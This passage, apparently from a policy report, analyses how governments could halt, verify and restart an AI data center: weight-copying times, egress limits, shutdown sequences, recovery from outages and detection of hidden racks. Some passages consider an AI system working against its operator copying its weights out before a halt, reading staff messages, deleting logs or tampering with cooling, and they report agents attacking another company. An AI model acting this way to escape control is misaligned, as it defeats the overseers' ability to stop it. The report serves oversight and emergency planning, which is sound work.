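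ChatGPT and Claude had outages that same morning. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* compared the companies' timelines and found a weakness in AI failover plans. A customer who kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could have lost both for a while.

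A service spread over many sites may also depend on one shared component. On November 21, 2026, maintenance on a database disabled part of the system that OpenAI uses to check users' identities. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that up to three-quarters of requests failed during the 211-minute outage. The database had two working copies for reading, and both failed together. If a component like this were in the host country, halting the building that housed it could interrupt a service worldwide. The interruption would be much wider than the government intended, and the operator could end it by rebuilding the database elsewhere, since the weights would be unharmed.

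### How quickly a copy can leave

If no other site has the model yet, someone can send it there. The minimum time is

time = size ÷ bandwidth

A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits (eight bits per byte), so copying it takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Transfers take longer if the drives or the receiving system are slow, or if other traffic shares the link. Even at half speed, a copy over the 100-gigabit link would take little more than five minutes.

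Two terabytes is a realistic size for a large model's weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). It has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes as four-bit. At four bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes, and parts kept at higher precision probably account for the rest. Copying K3 takes about two minutes at 100 gigabits per second and 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

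These times are short compared with the notice governments and grid operators have given. The table shows how many full copies of a two-terabyte model could leave one after another during each notice period.

| Time allowed | Where it applied | Copies at 100 Gb/s | Copies at 10 Gb/s | Highest speed at which no full copy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Crusoe's deadline to curtail in Texas | 11 | 1 | 8.8 Gb/s |
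| 60 minutes | ERCOT's normal notice to Crusoe | 22 | 2 | 4.4 Gb/s |
| 90 minutes | Telephone deadline for Anthropic in June 2026 | 33 | 3 | 2.9 Gb/s |
| 2 hours | Hydro-Québec's notice to cryptocurrency miners | 45 | 4 | 2.2 Gb/s |
| 24 hours | Texas's paid reliability service | 540 | 54 | 0.18 Gb/s |

For a finished commercial model, the notice period may make no difference, because the operator already has copies elsewhere. It matters more for a training run whose newest checkpoint exists only at the site. It also matters if an intruder, a disloyal employee or an AI system working against its operator learns of the order. In those cases, officials should have the carriers isolate the network before giving notice.

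Some operators already limit how fast data can leave. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it introduced preliminary controls that restrict outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the weights. This slows copying and gives security systems time to detect and block the unusual traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, no thief can take more than that over the network.

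The limit has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. At about 6 kilobytes per thousand-word answer, a site that sends 10,000 answers a second needs 480 megabits per second. If the operator capped outgoing data at that speed, a thief would need more than nine hours to copy out the two-terabyte model, even using the whole link. In 30 minutes, the thief could copy only about 5 percent of it. A research site with no outside users might manage with a thousandth of that speed, which would stretch the copying to more than a year. Text compresses much better than weights do, so an operator could compress the answers and tighten the limit further.

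A network limit doesn't apply to drives that people carry, and one 30-terabyte drive can hold 15 copies of the model. The draft standard would require larger transfers to be made on encrypted drives under physical safeguards, and would ban direct network links between the protected areas that hold weights at different sites. The draft acknowledges that training across several sites might become impractical. But a host government could contain a site built this way much more easily, because guards could watch the doors while the network limit slowed other transfers.

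### Data centers and ordinary computers

In an appendix on emergencies to their paper on halting AI, Barnett and colleagues recommend finding the hardware on which a rogue system runs, for example through its internet address, and slowing the system's spread by making cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms verify their customers' identities. They also write there that shutdown is fairly straightforward in data centers but may be impossible on personal computers. They give controls at data centers their highest readiness rating, which is for measures with no technological hurdles, and controls on consumer computers their lowest.

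Officials can shut down a model at any one site they can identify and enter, but it may be running at many. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. That is less than one rack at the example site, which could run 675 copies on its 43,200 accelerators. A small data center that isn't listed in any public database could run one. When Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, as Willison noted. Taking K3 out of service would have required orders to all seven, possibly in several countries, and a search for everyone else who had downloaded the weights. Nobody could have been sure that the search had found them all.

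The size of a model affects how easily someone could run a copy after a halt. K3 fits on a two-terabyte consumer drive, but running it takes much more hardware. Notebookcheck suggests an NVIDIA server with 1,440 gigabytes of accelerator memory. That is slightly less than the size of the file, so the server would have to keep part of the model outside that memory.

Splitting the model among home computers is possible in principle but very slow. K3 performs its calculations in 93 successive layers, which average about 17 gigabytes each. If 93 computers held one layer each, every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. At 20 milliseconds per step, a typical delay between homes, one token would take almost two seconds and a thousand-word answer about 40 minutes. The group could work on many answers at once, but it would stall whenever a computer went offline, unless another held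 the same layer.

A smaller model, with 30 billion weights stored at four bits each, needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. Notebookcheck expects developers to distill K3 by training a smaller model to imitate it, and hopes the result will run on consumer machines. That model would probably be less capable than K3. Once people had downloaded it to thousands of computers, no authority could find and stop every copy.

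For now, the strongest models still depend on hardware that is mostly in data centers, so a halt can reach the machines that run them even when it can't reach every stored copy. That advantage will shrink as small models improve. For widespread systems, Barnett and colleagues suggest studying last-resort measures that include shutting down parts of the electricity grid. A blackout would stop desktop computers but leave the model on their drives, ready to run when the power returned.

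### Effects outside the site

Stopping an AI agent's model does not undo any changes the agent made elsewhere before the halt. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that someone has to close each of them. Agents can also affect systems other than the operator's, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Effect | Who may be able to undo it | What can prevent that |
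|---|---|---|
| Email or public post | The recipient's email provider, or the website | People may have read, copied or acted on it |
| Bank transfer | The banks involved | The recipient may have moved the money |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Usually only the recipient, by sending the money back | The recipient may refuse or be unknown |
| Changed or deleted records | Their owner, from a backup | Restoring the backup may also remove later, legitimate changes |
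| Scheduled task | The service that will run it | Nobody may know that it exists |
| New account or rented server | The company that provides it | It may be under another name or in another country |

Revoking the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services) stops it from starting anything new under those accounts. The firms that run the services can usually do this in minutes, wherever the model is. They may have to cancel scheduled tasks separately, since some services keep running a task after its creator loses access.

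Undoing the rest requires a record of what the agent did. The best record is often the log of the program that carried out the agent's requests, which may be on a different server from the model. Officials should have that server's operator preserve the log before anyone shuts the server down. Without the log, each bank, email provider and database owner would have to search its own records for the actions of an agent that may have used an ordinary employee's account.

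Some effects last after a halt even when everyone knows about them. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computers, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent frees the electricity at once, but the plants take days to return to full capacity. Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safes in the systems an AI might disrupt, such as power grids, stock markets and supply chains. For the desalination plants, a protected power supply and a few days of stored water would help more than a faster way to switch off the data center.

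## Restarting after a halt

Most halts leave the weights and checkpoints on the drives, so an operator can usually resume the work. If staff cancelled a training job but left the machines on, they can start it again in minutes. Recent outages suggest that full recovery from a site-wide power loss takes between six hours and a day, even without fire damage.

### The order of a restart

Each layer of a data center depends on others. Racks need cooling, machines need the network and the control plane, and workloads need storage. A hard power-off adds work at almost every step of the restart.

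| Step | After an orderly shutdown | Extra work after a hard power-off |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Close the breakers block by block | Find and reset any that tripped |
| Cooling | Start the pumps and chillers and check the flow | Clear faults that keep them from starting |
| Network and control plane | Start them in a planned order | Correct records of what was running where |
| Storage | Start it and connect it to the machines | Repair data from interrupted writes |
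| Machines | Test the accelerators and their links | Replace more failed parts |
| Workload | Load the final checkpoint | Repeat the work since the last regular checkpoint |

Staff restore power in blocks because power supplies draw a brief surge when they start, and because a fault is easier to find in a small block. If they added 50 racks every ten minutes at the example site, all 600 would have power in just under two hours.

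A dense rack can overheat within minutes without cooling, so the pumps and chillers have to start first, and they often need staff to intervene. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage dip knocked a chiller controller offline at a Dutch data center that Google uses. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the water pumps failed to restart until staff switched them to manual control, and that the hall reached 44°C.

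The control plane, the software that manages the servers, can make restarting just as difficult. Nebius, a company that rents out accelerators, had to restart a whole US region in August 2026 after a storm stopped the cooling and the servers overheated. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) explains that the company's recovery software was meant for isolated failures and tried only once to restart each interrupted virtual machine (a share of a computer that behaves like a whole one). About two-thirds of the attempts failed, mostly because the system's records still showed disks attached to machines that had lost power.

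Storage systems keep several copies of each piece of data on different machines, and a hard power-off can interrupt a write after it has updated only some of the copies. Recovery is slow because the software has to compare the copies and repair any that differ before workloads can safely restart.

Next, staff test the machines. Most large training runs synchronize all their accelerators, so one faulty accelerator can stall the rest. If 1 percent of the example site's 10,800 machines failed to restart, staff would have to repair or replace 108 of them.

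Loading the saved work is comparatively quick. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-accelerator cluster, found that its machines read checkpoints at about 150 gigabytes per second on average. At that speed, a two-terabyte checkpoint loads in 13 seconds, and copying a one-terabyte model from shared storage to each of the example site's 600 racks would take just over an hour.

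The accelerators also have to set up connections with one another. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that this took about 200 seconds for 98,000 accelerators at Meta. The first training step then took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A full restart took up to ten minutes, which is a fair estimate of the time needed to undo an order that only cancelled a training job.

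Salpekar and colleagues shortened the interruption to three minutes by dividing the run into groups of accelerators that each hold the full training state. When one group fails, the others keep training, and the failed group later copies the latest state from their memory. This doesn't help after a whole-site halt, because every group loses the state in its memory and has to load the stored checkpoint.

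### How much work a sudden stop loses

An orderly shutdown with a final save loses almost no work. If a sudden stop is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints, as *GoCkpt* (2025) also assumes for random failures:

lost accelerator-hours = accelerators × hours between checkpoints ÷ 2

If the example site saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden stop loses an average of 15 minutes of work, or 43,200 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 10,800 accelerator-hours. The costs below again assume $3 per accelerator-hour.

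| Checkpoint interval | Average time lost | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 10,800 | $32,000 |
| 33 minutes, as at Meta | 17 minutes | 12,000 | $36,000 |
| 2.2 hours, as in Lablup's study | 1.1 hours | 47,500 | $143,000 |
| Final save before the stop | 100 seconds to write it | 1,200 | $3,600 |

Half an hour is therefore realistic for a very large run. Meta saves the run's state every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. The formula also fits the smaller cluster fairly well, where Lablup measured an average loss of 0.98 hours per abnormal stop.

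Officials who can't wait for a final save could ask the operator when the last one finished, though asking also gives the operator notice. A cut five minutes after that save would lose 3,600 accelerator-hours of work, compared with 18,000 for a cut 25 minutes after it.

Companies save this often because large runs fail often. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 accelerators was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues have since estimated one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 accelerators. At that rate, a run using all 43,200 accelerators at the example site would fail about every 42 minutes. Their figures from a run on 32,000 accelerators imply a failure at the site about every two hours. Either way, the operator already deals with a dozen or more sudden stops a day, and a government's power cut would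 lose no more work than one of them.

Restarting the site takes much more accelerator time than redoing the lost work. Twenty hours of idle accelerators come to 864,000 accelerator-hours, 80 times the average amount of work lost with half-hourly checkpoints.

### Recovery times in 2026

The times below start when machines or services began to fail. Fire damage played no part in any of these outages.

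| Outage | Why the machines stopped | Power or cooling back | Services back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, October | Batteries ran out | 1 hour 20 minutes | About 6 hours for most customers |
| Microsoft, West US, February | Batteries ran out | 1.5 hours for 90% of racks, 3.5 hours for all | 20 hours |
| Microsoft, West US 2, May | Cooling failed | 1.6 hours | 7.6 hours for 95% of virtual machines, 22 hours for the last service |
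| Nebius, United States, August | Cooling failed | About 1.5 hours | 22 hours for all reserved accelerators |
| Nebius, northern Europe, February | Brief power interruption | Minutes | 22 hours for the last customers |

The London outage most closely resembles a government halt. Google Cloud (2026) traces it to a fault in an underground cable that supplied the site. Staff had disconnected a second feed for repairs, but a misconfigured controller detected voltage on it and did not start the generators. The batteries ran out after seven minutes. Much the same would happen if a government cut the grid supply and ordered the operator to keep the generators off.

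Most of the outage came after the power had returned. Staff switched to a standby grid connection and restored power to the halls after 80 minutes. The network returned 25 minutes later. It took nearly two and a half more hours before storage had recovered enough that engineers could prepare to let traffic back in. They held back some services that would have slowed the repairs.

Microsoft's West US outage lasted longer because more went wrong during the recovery. According to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (2026), many machines in two of the six storage groups could not start because downloads of essential startup files timed out. Storage took 11 hours to recover. The remaining machines took about 15.5 hours, partly because so many simultaneous repairs overloaded the recovery system. Azure (2026) also named storage as the main cause of delay after the May outage. Staff had to check the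 data in sequence and could do little to speed this up.

Practice can shorten a restart. A data center in Portland, Oregon, that the internet company Cloudflare uses lost all power in November 2023 and again in March 2024. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman report in *Major data center power failure (again)* that the first cold start took roughly 72 hours and the second about 10. Cloudflare had spent much of the time between the two outages preparing for another failure.

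There is less evidence on orderly shutdowns. In the Dutch outage, Google deliberately switched off the machines it could still reach. One service was working normally again five and a half hours after the cooling recovered, and another took more than eleven hours. Recovery was no faster than in London, but the comparison is rough because some of the Dutch equipment had already overheated or lost power. An orderly shutdown protects data, but staff still have to complete the whole restart sequence.

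Most of these sites served thousands of customers running different software. An AI site with one operator and a few large jobs should be simpler to restart, but Nebius, which specializes in AI, needed 22 hours. A reasonable planning estimate for restarting the example site is a day after a hard power-off and half a day after an orderly shutdown.

These estimates apply to halts of hours or days. After months without power, the batteries may have run down, the coolant may need replacing, and the digital certificates that machines use to identify one another may have expired. Some of the staff who knew the system may also have left.

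### Separating fire damage from loss of power

Two South Korean fires caused much longer outages. The first began at 3:30 p.m. on October 15, 2022, in a basement battery room at a data center in Pangyo. The data center housed about 32,000 servers for Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. Data Center Dynamics' *South Korea's government to grill Kakao after data center fire* reports that the building's power was cut immediately and that the fire took around eight hours to put out.

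The servers at the Pangyo data center stopped because they had no power. The fire did not directly damage them, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao and Naver Services Disrupted*. Choi's *Kakao "About Half of Servers Recovered"* reports that about 12,000 of them were running again the next day. But the site did not have full power until around 5 a.m. on October 19, according to Lee's *SK C&C "Pangyo Data Center Power Supply Completed"*.

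Most of that three-and-a-half-day delay probably came from the fire, because crews had to put it out and make the electrical system safe before they could restore full power. A government that opens a breaker leaves the electrical equipment intact and can close the breaker when it chooses. Operators would still have to restart the servers once power returned, as Kakao did. Kakao's manual called for recovery within 20 minutes, which was far too optimistic for a site of that size.

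The second fire, on September 26, 2025, hit a government data center in Daejeon. It destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). The government expected to need up to a month to rebuild the destroyed systems elsewhere, including two weeks to obtain equipment, a delay that a halt avoids if it destroys nothing.

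The other 551 systems, which were undamaged, are more relevant, and they were also slow to return. By the morning of September 28, staff had restarted 763 of the site's 767 core security devices and more than half of its network equipment, according to Asia Economy's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. Yet on the 13th day only 167 of the 647 systems were working, as Asia Economy's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%* (2025) reports. Even if all 167 were undamaged, 384 undamaged systems were still down.

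Loss of power alone can hardly explain a delay of nearly two weeks, because the 2026 sites recovered much faster. Some of the undamaged systems probably relied on destroyed ones, and smoke or damage to the building may have kept others off. Daejeon is therefore better evidence about removing something other systems need than about cutting power. For example, officials who seized a site's shared storage could leave the remaining machines unable to do their usual work even after power returned.

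### What abrupt power changes do to equipment

In August 2026, after interviewing more than three dozen power experts, Bloomberg reported that rapid swings in AI data centers' power demand were already causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to fail early. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) describes batteries that operators had to replace within months or even weeks and small gas engines whose cranks had broken off. One source said that turbines at xAI's Colossus site had cracked. A person involved in financing data centers said that uptime at some sites was closer to 80 percent, although investors had assumed they would run around the clock.

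The swings happen because the accelerators in a training run start and pause together. A site whose load swings every five seconds goes through more than 17,000 swings a day, so a single halt adds little to this kind of wear. The report is therefore weak evidence that one shutdown would ruin a data center, but it suggests that some sites have worn batteries and generators, which might fail during a halt or delay the restart.

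Cutting off all the racks at once can do damage at a site with its own turbines, because the turbines lose their load and speed up until their controls reduce the fuel. Staff can avoid this by idling the racks in batches.

Cutting the power repeatedly is worse than cutting it once. On March 10, 2026, an electrical contractor's maintenance work interrupted power at a Nebius site, then caused three shorter interruptions while staff were recovering from the first. Nebius found that the later interruptions prolonged the outage, which lasted nine and a half hours. Some machines had also regained power before the control services they needed were working. A government that allows a restart should be reasonably sure it won't have to stop the site again that day.

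### The two sides of reversibility

An easy restart makes a mistaken halt cheaper. Suppose officials shut the example site for three days because of a false alarm, and the restart takes another day. At $3.1 million a day, the idle accelerators would cost the operator about $12 million. If officials had removed the racks, returning and reinstalling them would take weeks, at the same daily cost. Even $12 million is high by industry standards. In a survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, only one in five respondents put the cost of their latest major outage above $1 million, according to TechRepublic's *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*.

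Officials who can undo a halt can act on weaker evidence and correct themselves in stages, as the US government did when it let Anthropic's models return in June and July 2026. If every halt were permanent, they would have good reason to wait for proof, which might come too late.

But when a halt was justified, an easy restart helps the people the halt was meant to stop. A training run resumes from its checkpoint with nearly all its progress intact, so a three-day halt delays a dangerous model by about four days. Rehearsing recovery, as Cloudflare did, reduces a company's losses from a mistaken order, but it also lets the company resume sooner if a government becomes less vigilant.

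A government can make a restart easy for itself but hard for the operator. If it padlocks the site's breakers, officials with the keys can remove the locks in minutes, while the operator would have to break them. The locks would not stop a later government from restarting the data center, because it would inherit the keys and may want the tax revenue or computing power.

To prevent a later government from resuming the same run, officials would have to destroy something, and the checkpoints are the cheapest effective target. If a run had used the whole example site for 90 days and no copies existed elsewhere, deleting its checkpoints would erase 93 million accelerator-hours of work, worth about $280 million. The hardware would remain available for other uses. Anyone who wanted the model, including the operator if the order turned out to be a mistake, would need another 90 days at the same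 site to train it again.

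## Combining the means and checking the result

No single means would stop the example site quickly and completely without side effects, so officials would normally combine several. The order in which they act affects how much evidence survives and how much warning the operator gets. A small part of the site could still be running after it appears to have stopped, so they also need to check.

### Lessons from process plants

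Perez uses process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, as the model for a shutdown that has to follow a sequence. A running plant controls heat, pressure and reactive materials, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore design the shutdown sequence in advance, and trained operators carry it out under written procedures. US workplace safety law lets operators stop an operation "in a safe and orderly manner" even when a court halts it because of an imminent danger.

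A data center that loses power is much less dangerous. Shutting one down in the wrong order mostly harms information and people elsewhere. Investigators may lose evidence, a hospital may lose access to its records, and an AI agent may leave a set of payments half finished.

When the power fails at a data center, generators start and keep the computers running, which they could do for two days at the example site. Many industrial plants instead have automatic safety systems that commonly move the process toward a safe state when power fails. An official with experience of industrial shutdowns might therefore wrongly expect a power cut to be the safe default at a data center.

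Safety systems that run on software can also be attacked. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Someone could tamper with a data center's shutdown software in the same way, so any shutdown sequence should include a step that people can carry out by hand.

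### Three sequences at the example site

The table assumes that officials already have contacts at the operator, the carriers and the utility. In the first two sequences, the operator's staff take 15 minutes to confirm that the order is genuine, then obey it. In the third, the utility cuts the grid supply before officials reach the site.

| Time from the start | Operator order first | Network isolation first | Power first |
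|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Everything runs while staff confirm the order | Users and agents are cut off; training continues | Everything runs on generators |
| 30 minutes | Jobs have ended, and staff are shutting down machines | Officials are in the control room; jobs end if someone there has access | Everything runs, and the operator knows about the cut |
| 2 hours | All machines are off, and the AI company's links are closed | Machines are off, or training continues until someone with access arrives | No change |
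| 8 hours | Technicians have unplugged all 600 racks | The same, if staff had access or electricians opened the breakers | No change |
| 2 days | Inspectors have checked and sealed the racks | The same, or remote staff have just arrived | The diesel runs out at full load |

When the government starts by ordering the operator to shut down, staff call back to confirm the order. They then close the job queue, save a final checkpoint, copy the logs to separate storage and cancel the jobs. Shutting the machines down in batches takes another 45 minutes, so they are all off a little over an hour after the first call. The shutdown does not affect a hospital's servers in the same building.

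The main risk comes from the warning, because the site is still connected during those first 15 minutes, long enough to send five copies of a two-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit link. Staff could also delete records or move a training run to another site. Officials can limit these risks by setting a deadline, for example by having the carriers close the links if the site's power draw has not fallen sharply within 30 minutes.

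Isolating the network first prevents the operator from copying anything out over it after learning of the order. Officials enter the building as the carriers disable their ports, and give the order to the staff on site. But the accelerators keep running after the network is cut. If only remote staff have the passwords, training may continue for hours or days unless officials have the breakers opened by hand. Other tenants may also go offline if the carriers can't tell which links belong to whom.

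Isolation gives investigators time to save evidence that would be lost in a power cut. Copying the 20 terabytes of accelerator memory in one rack takes about 17 minutes at 20 gigabytes per second. If each group of eight racks can write to storage at that speed, copying the memory of the whole site takes a little over two hours, though a sample of racks would usually be enough.

Cutting the power first is the bluntest sequence. The generators take over within a minute, and the operator learns that someone is trying to halt the site. The cut works quickly only if officials have already made sure that the generators stay off. In that case, the batteries run out after about five minutes and all the racks stop together. This erases the contents of their memory, may damage the logs, and leaves every other tenant without power.

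*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort because an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. That is too optimistic for the example site, where officials would have to deal with the grid feeds, the batteries and dozens of generators. It is more accurate for a site whose accelerators have no backup power, where cutting the power first is the fastest of the three sequences.

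### Choosing a sequence

If the operator is cooperative, officials should start with the order. It costs the least and leaves the people who know the site in charge of the shutdown. Officials can still ask the carriers to stand by in case the staff are less helpful than expected.

If the operator refuses, or seems likely to, officials should isolate the network and enter the building at the same time. They can then ask the cloud company or building owner to shut down the racks. If both refuse, electricians can turn off the generators' controls and open the breakers. Isolation also suits a legal dispute, because the carriers can restore the links within minutes if a court sides with the operator. But the site may keep training while the court decides, so isolation isn't enough if the government objects to the training itself.

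An operator that has lost control of its own systems needs a different approach, because an intruder or an AI system may be reading its messages. The closest official guidance concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks up files until the victim pays. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* advises victims to isolate affected systems immediately, and to do so at the network switches if several systems are affected. It warns that attackers may watch the victim's communications, so staff should coordinate the isolation by phone. Otherwise the attackers may move to other machines before the network goes down.

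CISA recommends switching machines off only if they cannot be disconnected, because switching them off destroys evidence in memory. Disconnecting first also makes sense for a data center under an intruder's control. Officials would phone the carriers and a few trusted employees, the carriers would close every link, and investigators would copy memory and logs before anyone shut down the machines. Staff should then use manual switches and breakers, since the control plane may no longer respond to their commands.

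That advice suits ransomware attacks, where leaving an isolated machine running for a few more hours usually puts only that machine's data at risk. A dangerous AI system might use the time to delete the logs or interfere with the cooling. If officials see signs of either, they should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

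Officials often won't know which kind of operator they are dealing with. If a dangerous model exists only at the site, isolating the network first is safer. Isolating it by mistake interrupts some customers' service for a few hours, but nobody can reliably recall a model that has already been copied. If the operator already runs the model at ten other sites, officials gain less from surprise and can issue the order first.

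### How officials would know that the site had stopped

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review ways for countries to check one another's AI activities. One option they consider is an emergency shutdown, in which an operator unplugs either the whole data center or particular chips. They rate both as feasible within a year, given strong political support. They assume the opponent is a well-funded state trying to cheat. A host government has an easier job, because the site is on its own territory and it can send in police and inspectors.

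The table covers the main methods in their study, along with ways each could miss a running machine.

| Method | What it detects | How it can miss something |
|---|---|---|
| Grid metering | Power that the site takes from the grid | Batteries, generators or turbines may be running the machines |
| Measurement of on-site generation | Power from each known generator, and the fuel it burns | The site may have batteries or an unlisted generator |
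| Thermal imaging | Hot exhausts and working coolers | It shows one moment, and the heat may be spread thinly |
| Cameras | People moving, replacing or reconnecting equipment | Some rooms may have no camera, and a picture doesn't show what a machine is computing |
| Inspectors | Which racks have power, and whether their serial numbers match the records | They may not know about every room, and things can change after they leave |
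| Unplugging particular chips or servers | Nothing by itself, but it makes a stop easy to see | Racks may contain batteries, and someone may plug them in again |

Thermal imaging can show which gas turbines are running, because a working turbine's exhaust is far hotter than its surroundings. Local officials had said that xAI was running only 15 of the turbines at its first data center near Memphis. The environmental law group SELC (2025) reported that thermal images showed nearly all 35 turbines running.

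The second case shows that a single flight can miss generators that are in regular use. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by a nonprofit newsroom, describes a drone flight in January 2026 over xAI's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Of 27 turbines without permits, 15 were running. Public records showed that at least 18 had run since November, so some of those were off when the drone passed. An operator that knew the flight times could switch off its generators and run its computers on batteries until the drone had gone.

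Fuel gauges provide a more continuous record. A generator that supplies 1 MW burns about 1,700 gallons of diesel a day. That is half a percent of all the fuel at the example site, and an inspector who checked only the total might attribute it to routine engine tests. But if the site's fuel is divided equally among 40 generator tanks, 1,700 gallons is 20 percent of the fuel in one tank. Officials should read every gauge separately, along with the counters that record how many hours each engine has run.

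Batteries can hide activity for a shorter time. Those at the example site hold about 6.7 MWh, enough to run six racks for more than eight hours if the racks were wired to draw on all of it. In practice, each battery usually serves only part of the site, so the racks would stop sooner. Still, a zero meter reading and cold generators on the first evening do not prove that everything is off.

Inspectors can find out whether any racks are still running by looking at them. If six of the 600 were still running, inspectors choosing racks at random would have to check 235 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At two minutes per rack, ten inspectors could check all 600 in two hours, so there is little reason to rely on a sample. The inspectors can then put numbered seals on the breakers and point cameras at the racks.

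Unplugging makes these checks easier. Scher and Thiergart give the example of stacking AI chips on a table, where a camera or a visitor can see that they are not in use. Removing accelerators from their machines would be too much work for a short halt, but technicians could hang each rack's loose power cables where a camera can see them. *AI Load Dynamics (2025)* describes racks of 72 accelerators with two separate power paths, so inspectors have to check both paths.

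A partial halt is harder to check. If a government bans training but lets a company keep serving its customers, the accelerators stay on and officials have to work out what they are computing. Large training runs are often detectable in a site's power demand. Scher and Thiergart note that training Llama 3.1 caused swings of tens of megawatts, but they think a determined operator could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20 percent slower.

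One proposal is to give inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The inspectors confirm that the machines are running an approved workload, record its pattern of power use and network traffic, and later compare new readings with that record. If the pattern changes, they inspect the code again. This could work for a service that changes little from week to week. A company that often updates its models and software would need frequent visits, and it might reasonably worry about exposing its secrets.

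The easiest halt to check is the withdrawal of a public service, because anyone can send it a request and see whether it responds. That test doesn't show whether the company still uses the model internally. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to help check many kinds of claim. Both would help here too, because even a small hidden workload needs someone to repair the machines and run the cooling, and that person may disclose it.

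### Could a meter or a thermal image reveal 1 MW?

Suppose the operator of the example site claims to have stopped all its AI workloads but keeps six racks running. Including a normal share of the cooling, the racks draw about 1 MW, and the diesel on site could power them for months. How far that 1 MW stands out on a meter depends on how much power the rest of the site draws.

If every other computer is off, lighting, security, ventilation and transformer losses might take 1 MW in total, so the hidden racks would double the reading. If the storage, networks and control machines stay on to preserve evidence, they and their cooling add about 2.5 MW, bringing the total to 3.5 MW. The hidden racks would raise that by more than a quarter, which would still be clear on the meter.

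Idle machines make detection much harder. Accelerators typically account for more than 70 percent of a rack's power, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster (2026)*. They save a lot of power when idle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles (2026)* gives 72.5 watts for an idle H100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, or about a tenth of its maximum. Other equipment saves less. The two servers without GPUs in *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing (2026)* still drew 54 and 66 percent of their maximum power when idle. If the example site's racks behave similarly, then

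idle power = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25% of full power

The 600 racks would draw about 20 MW when idle, or 24 MW with cooling. In the H100 machines, the processors and accelerators alone idled at about 12 percent of full power. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants (2026)* assumes that an idle H100 server draws 2.5 kW, or 45 percent of the 5.6 kW it draws at work. The estimate is therefore rough, and with those two ratios the idle site could draw from 12 to 44 MW.

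Running the six racks at full power would add only about 0.7 MW to the idle site's total, because they already draw a quarter of their full power when idle. A change in the weather could alter the cooling load by as much.

| State of the other racks | Reading without the hidden work | Added by the hidden work | Would the grid meter reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, with storage also off | 1 MW | 1 MW | Yes |
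| Off, with storage and networks on | 3.5 MW | 1 MW | Yes, if officials know the normal reading |
| On but idle | About 24 MW | 0.7 MW | Probably not |
| Working normally | About 99 MW | 1 MW | No |

Whether officials know what the meter should read matters more than the meter's accuracy, since even a 10 percent error on a 2 MW reading is only 0.2 MW. An operator could leave every light and fan on while officials record the normal level, then turn them off when hidden racks start, to offset the power they draw. If the racks run on a generator, the grid meter won't show their power use.

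Measuring each rack's power solves most of these problems. A working rack draws about 130 kW, an idle one about 33 kW and an unplugged one nothing. Electricians can clip sensors around the supply cables, so they don't have to trust the operator's software. If the racks are on, a raised reading could still have an innocent explanation, because accelerators can draw extra power when a program is loaded but has nothing to do. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters (2026)* found this on all six types of GPU system it covered.

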